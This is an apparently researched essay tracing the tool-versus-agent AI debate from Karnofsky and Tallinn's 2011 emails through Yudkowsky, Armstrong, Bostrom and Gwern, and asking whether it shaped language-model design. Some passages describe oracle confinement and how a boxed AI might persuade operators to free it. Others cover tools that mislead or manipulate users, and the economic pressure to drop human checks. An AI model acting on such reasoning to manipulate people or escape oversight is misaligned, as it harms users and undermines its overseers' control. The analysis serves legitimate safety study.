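# Did the tool AI versus agent AI debate shape how language models were built?

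## What tools, oracles and agents are, and how influence could be shown

Tool AI, oracle AI and agent AI are three designs for advanced AI that differ in how much the system does on its own. A tool works out information or a plan and displays it, leaving every action to a person. An oracle only answers questions. An agent chooses actions to pursue a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. From 2011 onward, writers who worried about the dangers of very capable AI argued over which of these designs people should build. Some held that a system that only advised people would bring most of the benefits with far less of the danger. Others replied that an adviser could also do plenty of harm, or that people would soon turn it into an agent.

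The debate was about machines that did not yet exist. Developers went on to build language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to produce more text. These became chat assistants, which answer users' requests in conversation, and later agents, which work through long tasks, such as writing software, over many steps. A cautious person in 2012 would have recommended roughly this order, with advice before action. But we would expect the same order if nobody had been cautious, because answering a question is easier than finishing a day's work. Looking at the finished products therefore will not settle whether the debate helped cause that order.

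### One route, three systems

Holden Karnofsky introduced tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) with the example of Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. The app also displays alternative routes. According to Miriam Daniel in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (2026), it now shows the tradeoffs of each, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll.

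The same announcement introduced Ask Maps, which takes questions in ordinary language. Someone heading for the Grand Canyon can ask for recommended stops along the way and get them with directions and arrival times. If it did only that, Ask Maps would be a specialised oracle.

A driverless car drives the route itself. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's driverless taxis had reached 14 cities. The passenger picks the destination, and the car chooses its lane, its speed and when to brake without anyone approving each choice.

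All of these systems need some knowledge of roads and some way to tell a good route from a bad one. They differ in what they do with the result. Karnofsky described the difference as a change to one line of a two-line program. In the first line, the program calculates which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. In the second line, a tool summarises that calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and the other options that scored well, while an agent executes A. He argued that where programmers can separate the two lines, they can always choose the version that reports the result.

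The line between a tool and an oracle is harder to draw. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition doesn't specify how the oracle works internally. In some versions it has the goal of answering well, and it might mislead the questioner to achieve that goal. Karnofsky meant a tool to have no goals, and so no motive to mislead anyone. Not everyone accepted that this made tools a separate category. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, the charity that Karnofsky was criticising, called tool AI a "planning Oracle". A developer who talks about oracles may therefore have the argument about tools in mind.

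"Agent" is the oldest and loosest of the three words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from computer science in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The earliest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so it includes thermostats. A narrower 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires that a system's actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

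Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree and score systems on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. They give a Waymo car 4 for both autonomy and efficacy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to a browser and other software, gets 3 for both. ChatGPT-3.5, which has only a chat window, gets 2 for both. Its efficacy score is above zero because what it writes can change what its readers think and do. The car scores 2 for generality, lower than the two language models, which each score 3.

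The three-way division is coarse, and real products can fit more than one category. By August 2026, Ask Maps could act as well as answer questions. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) describes how a user can ask for a particular noodle dish to collect on the way home. Ask Maps finds restaurants along the route and, once the user has chosen one, puts the dish in an online shopping cart. Filling the cart is a small action, and the user still reviews the order and makes the purchase, which is the step that matters.

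### How a language model comes to answer, and to act

Developers make a language model in stages. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict each next piece of an immense quantity of text, and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about roads and cities but only continues text. Given the question "What is the quickest way to the station?", it may answer, or it may just as easily add four more questions, as a phrasebook would.

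Developers turn the base model into a chat assistant by training it further. They can give it examples of good answers to copy. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and a reward makes similar outputs more likely. No simple program can check whether travel advice is good, so reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, bases the reward on human judgments. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. For mathematics and computer code, a machine can often check the result, so developers can reward success directly.

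None of this gives the model any means of acting. Developers provide that with an agent scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results to it. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of "agent", settled in 2025 on language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". "Tool" here means software that the model can call, such as a search engine, which is different from its meaning in "tool AI". A model that uses tools in this sense is an agent, which is what tool AI was supposed to replace.

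The same model output can be advice or an action, depending on whether a scaffold carries it out. "Book the 9:40 train" is a suggestion when it appears on a traveller's screen, but it leads to a purchase when it is sent to a program with access to a ticket website and a credit card. A developer can therefore choose between a tool and an agent when deciding what the training rewards, whether to build a scaffold, or what the scaffold may do without asking.

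### Three claims about safety and design

"Worries about safety shaped language models" could mean any of the following:

1. The tool/agent argument shaped design. Some developers built systems to answer instead of act because they believed that leaving action to people was safer. (Influence could also run the other way, if the replies persuaded developers that tools would not last and that they should prepare for agents.)
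2. Other safety reasoning shaped design. Developers made a basic choice for the sake of safety, but for reasons that had nothing to do with whether the system acts.
3. Safety reasoning shaped only limits and presentation. Developers built what they did for profit, convenience or scientific interest, and concern about safety then decided where the system stops, what it refuses and how it describes itself.

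RLHF illustrates why the tool/agent argument should be kept apart from other safety reasoning. Suppose a laboratory adopts RLHF because its researchers doubt that anyone can write down what people want as a formula. That is a safety reason, and it affects the core of the system, but it concerns what the system aims at and applies to a robot as much as to a chatbot. Proof that the laboratory reasoned this way would not help show whether the tool/agent argument had any influence.

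The claim about limits is more modest and much easier to satisfy. When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works a web browser, in January 2025, Willison noted that the demonstration version frequently asked users for confirmation before continuing. Users could also take control, for instance to enter card details. Each pause let a person intervene before Operator acted, as with a tool, but OpenAI had still built Operator to act.

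The choice to build a tool may also have had nothing to do with safety. Both sides of the 2012 exchange described ways this could happen, though neither set out to. Karnofsky wrote that practically all software already could run as a tool, and usually did. If that is right, a company that sells an AI for answering questions is following ordinary practice, and its choice needs no special explanation. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* disputed this, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking permission. In his view, software consults people when their advice is worth the trouble, and more often than not it isn't.

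If Yudkowsky's account applies to language models, companies would keep a person in charge of every action while the models make too many mistakes to work unsupervised, then remove the person as the models improve. Because this would produce chat assistants first and agents later, that order alone does not show that the safety debate caused it.

### Four signs of influence

The most direct evidence would be a citation, in which the builders named the argument when they explained their choice. A citation alone is weak evidence, because a company may cite safety for a choice it would have made anyway; "we held this back out of caution" sounds better than "it wasn't ready". The absence of a citation is also hard to interpret, because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models, and engineers can absorb an idea without remembering where they met it. Still, without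 a citation, the only evidence is often a resemblance. For example, Ask Maps stops short of the purchase, as an advocate of tool AI might wish, but the reason Daniel gives is convenience, since users can "easily review and complete" the order.

Using the same words as the debate does not count as citing it either. A developer has to cite the argument that AI is safer when people, rather than the AI, take the actions. Willison reproduces a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs called the computers of the day tools and predicted that the next stage would be computers as "agents", but Jobs was talking about helpfulness, a quarter of a century before the debate over AI risk used the same words.

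Timing means that the developers knew the argument before they chose. This test is mostly useful for ruling out influence, since an argument cannot have shaped a decision made before the developers heard it. Passing the test proves little, because people know many arguments that they don't act on, and someone who followed the 2012 exchange closely may have come away agreeing with Yudkowsky. The dates can also mislead, because a company usually explains a design when it launches the product, perhaps long after it settled the design, and by then a justification is easy to mistake for a motive.

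One of the four signs is that the choice gave up capability or revenue. It is the hardest sign to fake, because companies seldom give up either for principles they do not hold. But they also give up revenue for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. It is also hard to judge from outside how much a laboratory gave up. A laboratory that withholds an agent that fails at most of its tasks has given up very little, and outsiders rarely learn how well the withheld version worked.

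Contrast would mean showing that developers who did not know the argument chose differently. This comes closest to an experiment, but nobody assigned the developers to groups at random. They differ in money, staff and customers, and any of these might explain why one built an assistant and another built something else. They also copy each other. If one laboratory made a chat assistant for safety reasons and its rivals copied it because it sold, every company would end up with the same product, and there would be no contrast to find even though the argument had influenced the first laboratory.

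The signs of influence are much stronger evidence together because they fail for different reasons. Imagine a mapping company that has a working driverless car but sells only the map. Its engineers read the case for tool AI years ago and cited it in their planning memo. The car would have earned more, and a rival whose staff had never come across the argument has put its own cars on the road. Together, these facts would be hard to explain without the argument's influence. If the engineers had written instead that the car might hit a cyclist, they would still have acted on a safety concern, but one that a more reliable car would resolve. If the company had sold the car with a button to confirm each journey, caution would have added a limit without changing the underlying design. If the car had never worked, the company could not have chosen to sell the map instead.

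## 2011 to 2014: the proposals for tool and oracle AI, and the first replies

The argument over tool AI began with a charity review. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and people kept asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. The institute expected someone to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people at every kind of intellectual work. It also expected the machine to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world to get the highest score it could. The institute's researchers therefore wanted to find a utility function that would be acceptable to people, a project they called Friendly AI. Karnofsky doubted that an AGI would have to reshape the world.

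On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky raised this doubt with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Their phone call led to six weeks of emails, and they agreed to publish all of it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky said that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers could have it report the result instead of acting on it.

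Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was also on the call. He doubted that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened, but he gave no opinion in the transcript on a machine that only reports. At least one future lab head had therefore heard the argument about a decade before he had a chat assistant to design. The timing makes influence possible but is weak evidence for it.

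### A program that only reports

In an email of 18 May, Karnofsky wrote out what he called the "Google Maps AGI" in pseudocode, a sketch of a program meant for people to read. It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed that this needs no more than a person's ability to understand what a speaker wants.
2. A loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, a list that stays fixed while the program runs.
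3. For each action, `prediction_function` works out what would happen if someone took it. It relies on a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process.
4. `utility_function` gives the predicted outcome a score.
5. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores the action as `$leading_action`.
6. When the loop ends, `report` displays the winning action. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and different assumptions.

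Suppose the user wants the quickest way to the station, and the program predicts that three routes would take 25, 18 and 40 minutes. It stores and displays the 18-minute route. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would only need to replace `report` with an instruction to drive the route.

Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. He asked Tallinn which function was a cause for concern, and Tallinn picked the same one. Tallinn argued that anything that could predict the world that well would itself be a formidable intelligence, and he saw no guarantee that running it would have no side effects. On the phone he had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computer hardware to answer a question. He later called the function "a rug" that hid all the potential issues. Karnofsky replied that people regularly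 imagine the consequences of an action without performing it. He saw prediction as a calculation on data and didn't see how it would interfere with the world.

Karnofsky's confidence depended on a guess about how AGI would arrive. He expected researchers to work out how human prediction works, write it as code and run it on better hardware, much as computers had overtaken people at arithmetic without rewriting their own code. He found it hard to imagine a general intelligence that learned by trial and error, since that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. In a program written by hand, a programmer can point to the line that predicts and the line that reports. Training produces a language model's prediction function by adjusting the model's numbers until its predictions are good. Developers can still decide whether a scaffold carries out what the model writes,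 so some of the separation survives, but they cannot read the calculation itself as Karnofsky assumed.

Tallinn also argued that a harmless predictor would not stay harmless for long. Someone could write a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step. In his example, the program queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He said competing groups would want to build such loops to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person to respond. Karnofsky conceded that adding one would "probably though not definitely" be easy. The scaffolds that developers now put around language models are loops of this kind.

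The two men agreed that the reporting machine would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about someone connecting it to a badly chosen goal. He called a tool safe only in the sense that it would have no purposes of its own, so its owner could still use it to do harm.

Near the end of their exchange, Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that the first AGI would be a reporting machine, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than 10% simply because it required so many things at once, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. He thought their remaining disagreement came mostly from philosophy and intuitions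 about how people would behave, and much less from computer science.

### "Our default picture"

A year later Karnofsky made the argument on LessWrong, the web forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. He first estimated that launching a Friendly agent designed by the institute would have a greater than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. A tool allows for correction because the user sees the plan before anything happens, and can change the request and ask again. Researchers could also try out a utility function on a tool and see what it recommends before giving it to an agent.

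Karnofsky's post also forecast what form AGI would take. He wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of it, because ordinary software already worked that way. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with their scores without saying any of them aloud. He added, with less confidence, that intelligence seems to involve considering and scoring possible actions before taking any, so programmers should be able to leave out the acting.

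Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, and would simply be a better tool. Others pointed out that collecting data is a kind of action. He proposed starting with fixed data and perhaps a few safe ways of getting more, and having the tool explain any further collection it recommended. As people gained experience with it in a particular field, they could stop reviewing the steps that had proved reliable. He thus accepted that a tool might gradually become more independent, provided that people had tested each stage first.

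The strongest objection to Karnofsky's forecast was that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore research on Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop them with security measures. This works as a criticism of the institute's plans, but it is a weak defence of the forecast because he accepts that someone might build an agent.

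Karnofsky was just as bothered that the institute had published almost nothing about tools. In his reading, *Thinking inside the box* assumed that an oracle was an agent in a box, and a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which people often cited to show that AI would have goals, included goals in its definition of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, saw a draft and largely conceded this point. He wrote that Karnofsky's complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

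The closest earlier discussion Karnofsky could find was a post in which Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, to decide how to think. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, seemed to Karnofsky to be picturing something like a tool. People were therefore discussing the basic idea before it had a name.

### What "just make suggestions" leaves out

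Yudkowsky replied that tool AI might be the right design, but denied that this was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He also said that he would want almost the same team to build a tool as to build a Friendly agent, because the two would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. His main complaint was that Karnofsky had named the hard parts of his program without explaining how they worked. Yudkowsky counted four such parts, which he called "magical": the grasp of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner, and the explanation at the end.

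Even Google Maps can't check every possible route. The planner looks like the easiest component in the pseudocode only because it just tries everything. Yudkowsky would have started with A\* search, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance so it can explore promising routes first. Faster versions of it no longer guarantee the best route, and many problems have no good estimate to start from. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer.

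Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from the cube. First, the plan an AGI displays would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on what its shortcuts made easy to find, so it might differ from what the user would have chosen. Second, people solved the cube in 20 moves only by doing original research and writing new software. A planner that beat them would also need those abilities, which most people don't imagine when they read the word "calculate".

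Explaining a tool's recommendations is also difficult. A full explanation of a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. We could require explanations that people understand, but then the program would need some measure of how well people understand them, and it would choose what to display according to that measure.

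Yudkowsky tried to define the measure. The tool would choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs about the consequences as close as possible to reality. Its designers would hope that it does this by informing the user. But people act on what they read, so the message also affects what happens, and the tool can do just as well by changing the world to fit the user's beliefs.

He illustrated this with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports, with a stated reliability of 99.999%, that there is no cure and that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast was correct.

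Other measures would cause problems too. If the program scored messages by how good the outcome was, it might give a false explanation that led the user to do what it rated as good. If it scored them by how happy the user became, it might talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky's point was that "Just make suggestions" is an English sentence, and a programmer turning it into code has to choose something for the program to optimise. He didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

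### Ranking plans or ranking messages

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, had already raised related problems in *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012), published in May 2012, shortly after Karnofsky's post. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool for plans to prevent human suffering. The user would hope for a short list with "kill everyone" at the top and "cure all diseases" just below, and would pick the second. The real list might contain thousands of variations on killing everyone, with the good plans far down or missing. The plans would also be much harder to recognise, because each would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The user would have to rely on the tool's summary, so the quality of the summary was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

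The one real difference Armstrong found between a tool and an agent was that people carry out a tool's plan themselves and can stop partway. If the plan were to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would become suspicious after the second murder at the latest, so the plan would fail and the tool would not rank it highly. But for the same reason, the tool would rank a plan higher if people would not want to stop it until it was too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much", and preferred an oracle.

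Readers who discussed the post in its comments got closer to what the two sides disagreed about. In Karnofsky's program, *P* measures how good an outcome is, and the tool makes no attempt to increase it. It works out how much *P* each plan would produce and then prints the answer. Armstrong's tool chooses what to print according to the effects of printing it. We can write the difference as two searches:

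- **Ranking plans:** find the plan *a* for which *P*(the outcome if someone carries out *a*) is highest, and display *a*.
- **Ranking messages:** find the message *m* for which *P*(the outcome if people read *m*) is highest, and display *m*.

A program that ranks plans has no incentive to mislead anyone, because a misleading display doesn't improve any plan's score, but a program that ranks messages may have a strong incentive to do so. The two kinds of program are hard to keep apart. One commenter considered a request for a plan to build a sturdy bridge. The plan's value depends on whether the builders will accept it and follow it through. If the program takes that into account, the score depends on the builders' reaction to the plan and on anything that affects that reaction.

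The objection applies more directly to chat assistants than to Google Maps, the example that started the debate, because RLHF rewards messages for how people respond to them, whereas Google Maps ranks plans. An assistant that has learned to please its users may flatter them, which is far less dangerous than persuading humanity to accept a plan that would destroy it.

Other commenters thought that Yudkowsky and Armstrong had attacked only an extreme kind of tool. One complained under Yudkowsky's reply that Karnofsky had pointed to a vast space of possible AIs and Yudkowsky had dismissed all of it because a small part, planners able to do original research, was dangerous. Google Maps can't do original research, and it is obviously useful. Someone else asked how anybody knew the dangerous part was small, since it might include every tool powerful enough to be interesting. A third commenter replied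 that automated theorem provers had already found results that people hadn't, without rewriting their own code.

Readers of *Tools versus agents* similarly complained that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky meant one whose reasoning people could inspect, as engineers can with a simple spam filter. Another reader thought Armstrong's assumption was fair because most machine learning methods, apart from a few simple ones, were already harder to understand than the spam filter. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily people could inspect a program's reasoning. Yudkowsky brought up the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to work out why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good ways of finding out.

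The commenters had a good point about the tools that existed in 2012. They were less fair to Yudkowsky, because Karnofsky had included the extreme case in his own proposal. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky expected the reporting machine to be able to design all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, perhaps before it could improve its own code. The commenters' defence of route planners does not cover a machine that capable, though it suggests that a laboratory could build many useful tools before Yudkowsky's objections applied.

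### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

People who proposed oracles usually accepted that the AI might have goals, and tried to limit how it could act on them. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits Bostrom with the name. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey first released as a technical report in 2013, collected the main methods of confinement, many of them from the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Operators could isolate the oracle from the outside world and wipe its memory after each run. They could mix in questions whose answers they already knew, or leave something valuable where the oracle was forbidden to go and see whether it went there. They could also put the same question to several AIs and compare the answers.

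None of this can be completely secure, because people have to read what the oracle says. An oracle that understands human psychology could use its answers to persuade someone to release it. Keeping it ignorant of human beings would make it less likely to try, but it could then help with far fewer subjects.

The goal of answering well can also distort an oracle's answers. An oracle whose goal is accuracy might slant its answers now to get more hardware, if it predicted that the hardware would make it more accurate in the long run. An oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking very easy ones.

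Yampolskiy suggested letting people ask an oracle only "safe questions", which they could eventually have answered without it. A researcher with two possible cures for cancer could ask which to pursue first. She would have found the better one anyway, so the oracle saves time without changing the result. The restriction rules out questions that people could never answer by themselves, which are presumably the best reason to build a superhuman oracle.

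*Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought confinement was worth developing as a first line of defence, especially for a team that produced an AGI unexpectedly. They worried that the same team might put its AGI in a simple box and think its duty was done.

Bostrom brought these designs together in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An early version of his classification appears in one of Tallinn's emails from May 2011, with three types: oracles, genies and sovereigns. The published book has a fourth, the tool. The exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had taken place in between and is the likeliest reason for the addition, though this would be influence on a philosopher and not yet on anybody building an AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, and a set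 of study notes titled *From Superintelligence* summarise parts of his comparison. In outline, it runs as follows:

| Type | What it does | Can people confine it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Yes | Gives its operator great power, with little protection against foolish use |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Partly | As for an oracle, and it has to understand what the operator meant |
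| Sovereign | Acts in the world on an open-ended mandate | No | Its makers may have only one chance to get its goals right |
| Tool | Works as ordinary software does, without goals of its own | Depends on the design | A powerful search may find dangerous solutions |

How the options in the table compare depends on whether one fears the AI or the person controlling it. An oracle is the easiest to confine, which offers the most protection against the AI itself. But Bostrom thought it might give whoever asks the questions a decisive advantage over everyone else. A sovereign would be much harder to build safely, but once it was running with good goals, a power-hungry operator could not redirect it.

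Bostrom also described genies that show a preview of the expected results and let the operator cancel. Current agents mostly resemble genies, since they take an instruction, work on it and then wait. OpenAI's Operator, which paused to ask users for confirmation, came close to the version with a preview. Participants in the 2012 debate contrasted displaying a plan with executing it, and said little about systems that do both.

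On tools, Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky. Ordinary software is safe partly because programmers specify each step. People would want a superintelligent tool for problems where they can't specify the steps and can only describe what would count as a solution. The tool then has to search for a solution, and it may find one that fits the description but does terrible harm. A powerful search may also involve planning how to search, and more computers would help with almost any search. *Superintelligence 16*, the guide to this part of the chapter, read Bostrom as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. If he was right, a tool could start to behave like an agent without anyone designing it as one. He thought it might even be better to build an agent openly, since its designers would at least know where to look for its goals.

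The reading group was not entirely convinced. One objection was that a person who runs a modern constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge during the search. That is true of existing solvers, but Bostrom was talking about vastly more powerful searches, and nobody in 2014 could run one to see whether an agent would emerge.

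### What people would build, and what would be safe

All of these arguments concern a tool or oracle that people keep as they built it. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people would do so. An oracle is fairly easy to turn into an agent, and many people would have a reason to do it. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The US military was planning to move from weapons that need a human order before each attack to weapons that a human only supervises. With some missile defences, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Someone who was dying or losing a war might also free an AI for a small chance that it would save them.

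People can also keep the authority to make the final decision but stop exercising it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited concerns that as the medical profession came to trust APACHE, a program that advises doctors, doctors might follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Soldiers already had robots that located snipers and pointed them out. If the soldiers always fired where the robot pointed, giving the robot a gun would do little more than remove a formality. They concluded that oracles could be a useful stepping stone but could not solve the problem by themselves, even if a pure oracle was safer than an agent.

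Karnofsky's one answer to this was that the first team with a powerful tool could use it to prevent anyone else from building an AGI. But to do that, the team would have to gain enormous power over others, and he had named the pursuit of such power as the main danger of a tool.

Commenters in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread for discussing this part of his post, also argued about what people would build. Several thought that agents were inevitable. One said that a stock-trading tool that advised humans would lose to the automated traders already in the market. Another replied that human traders still existed, and that a smart adviser ought to make them more money. The first then agreed that there were two markets. Programs made all the fastest trades, while people working with software still dominated slower trading, although their share was probably shrinking.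 This distinction seems a better guide than either general claim, because how much a company gains by removing the person depends on how quickly the task has to happen and how much the person's judgment still adds.

Karnofsky had combined two questions that need separate evidence, and his critics mostly did the same. One is whether a tool would be safer than an agent, and the other is whether people would build tools if nobody told them to. Yudkowsky pointed out that factory robots don't make suggestions to human workers by flashing lights on a bracelet, and that AI programmers were more excited by self-driving cars than by maps. This weakens the forecast that AGI would be a tool by default, but an AGI that asked permission could still be safer than one that didn't. The example of the patient with the cheap cure shows how a tool might do harm, but it isn't evidence about what companies will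 sell. Someone can consistently think that tools are safer and that people will build agents anyway, which is roughly what Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded. The writer Gwern Branwen later made a full economic argument that people will build agents, and Karnofsky himself changed his mind about parts of his case.

The difference matters for judging influence because Karnofsky's safety argument could change a laboratory's plans only if his forecast was wrong. In 2012 the people trying to build AGI did not appear to share his view that tool AI was the default. Yudkowsky listed several who did not consider it the obvious answer, including Moshe Looks, who led AGI research at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who had founded DeepMind with Legg and had already raised several million dollars for it.

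## 2014 to 2019: the argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky had expected programmers to leave out the step in which a program acts. Over the next few years, other writers argued that people would put it back. Stuart Armstrong made the argument briefly in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable one. The best plan probably makes full use of it, so a tool that ranks plans correctly may recommend that she use it as an agent.

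A person using a tool AI can reject its recommendations. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern gave two reasons why people would give up that check and use agents instead. The economic argument is that agents get more done because they don't wait for a person. The intelligence argument is that systems get better, even at answering questions, when they can choose what to learn from and how. If both are right, developers who build only tools will have slower, less intelligent products than those of developers who build agents.

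### The person as the slowest step

If an insurance office uses an AI that takes ten minutes to assess a claim, and an employee takes another ten to check the result, each claim takes 20 minutes. Making the AI instant would cut that to ten, so the office would work only twice as fast, and no further improvement to the AI could help.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the AI's step takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one half, so the whole process can't become more than twice as fast, however large *s* gets. Gwern's own example was a share-trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision.

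The benefit of removing the employee grows as the AI improves:

| AI's time per claim | Claims per eight-hour day with the check | Claims per day without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24 | 48 | 2 times |
| 5 minutes | 32 | 96 | 3 times |
| 1 minute | about 44 | 480 | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | about 48 | 4,800 | 101 times |

At first, dropping the check only doubles the office's output, which may not be worth the extra mistakes. By the last row, a manager might accept quite a few mistakes for a hundredfold gain. Gwern likewise expected firms to replace people with AI that was worse in many ways, as long as it was much faster or cheaper.

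In the table, one employee checks every claim in full. The office could raise output and keep some oversight by hiring more checkers or checking only the largest claims. Extra staff wouldn't help a trading firm, though, because each trade has to be fast. In other work, checking takes up a tiny part of the total time. Gwern described an AI that picks out promising drugs for doctors to test on patients. If the trials take years, cutting the afternoon a doctor spends reading the list barely speeds up the work.

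The person using a tool may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and people picked among them. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Eventually, people mostly just prepared openings. Someone who only supervises also loses practice, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, and becomes less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

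Gwern thought that advice was only a substitute for what people want. A traveller using Google Maps, for example, would rather get to the destination without driving than be given good directions. He allowed that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, might slow the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to continue and agents to win unless they were "considerably worse". An unreliable agent is considerably worse than a good adviser, so the economic argument, like Yudkowsky's view of ordinary software, implies that advisers would come first and agents later.

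### How choosing helps a system learn

Gwern illustrated the intelligence argument with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the next move in records of human games. At that stage it was a tool in his sense, since it only made predictions from fixed data. Playing against itself, with a reward for winning, then took it from professional level to well above any human.

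Gwern sorted the choices that can improve a system into five levels. Applied to a Go program, they look like this:

1. **Within one calculation.** The program decides which parts of the board to concentrate on and how long to think. It can follow a dangerous line of play for many moves and quickly abandon a hopeless one.
2. **Within training.** It decides how much to adjust its numbers after an error, and which positions to study again.
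3. **In selecting data.** It asks for the examples that would teach it most. After thousands of quiet openings, it would learn more from an unusual fight.
4. **In designing the network.** A search program tries networks of different sizes and layouts and keeps the ones that play best.
5. **In the environment.** The program makes moves and sees what happens. Through self-play, AlphaGo reached positions that were in none of its human games.

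Choosing its own data helps a learner because some data is much more informative than the rest. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden boundary on a line from 0 to 1 by asking which side of the boundary a given point is on. If it asks about random points, it needs on the order of 1/ε questions to locate the boundary to within a small distance ε. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining interval, it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one thousandth, that is roughly ten questions instead of a thousand. Few real problems are this simple, but the example shows how much a learner can gain by choosing its data.

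Fixed data can also leave out the examples a system needs. Some strategies in Go, such as mirroring the opponent's moves, are so poor that they hardly appear in records of human games. A program that has studied only those records may respond badly to such a strategy, a weakness that self-play would expose. A collection of random robot-arm movements probably contains no successful grip, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements, but a robot that can try things out can build on its near misses.

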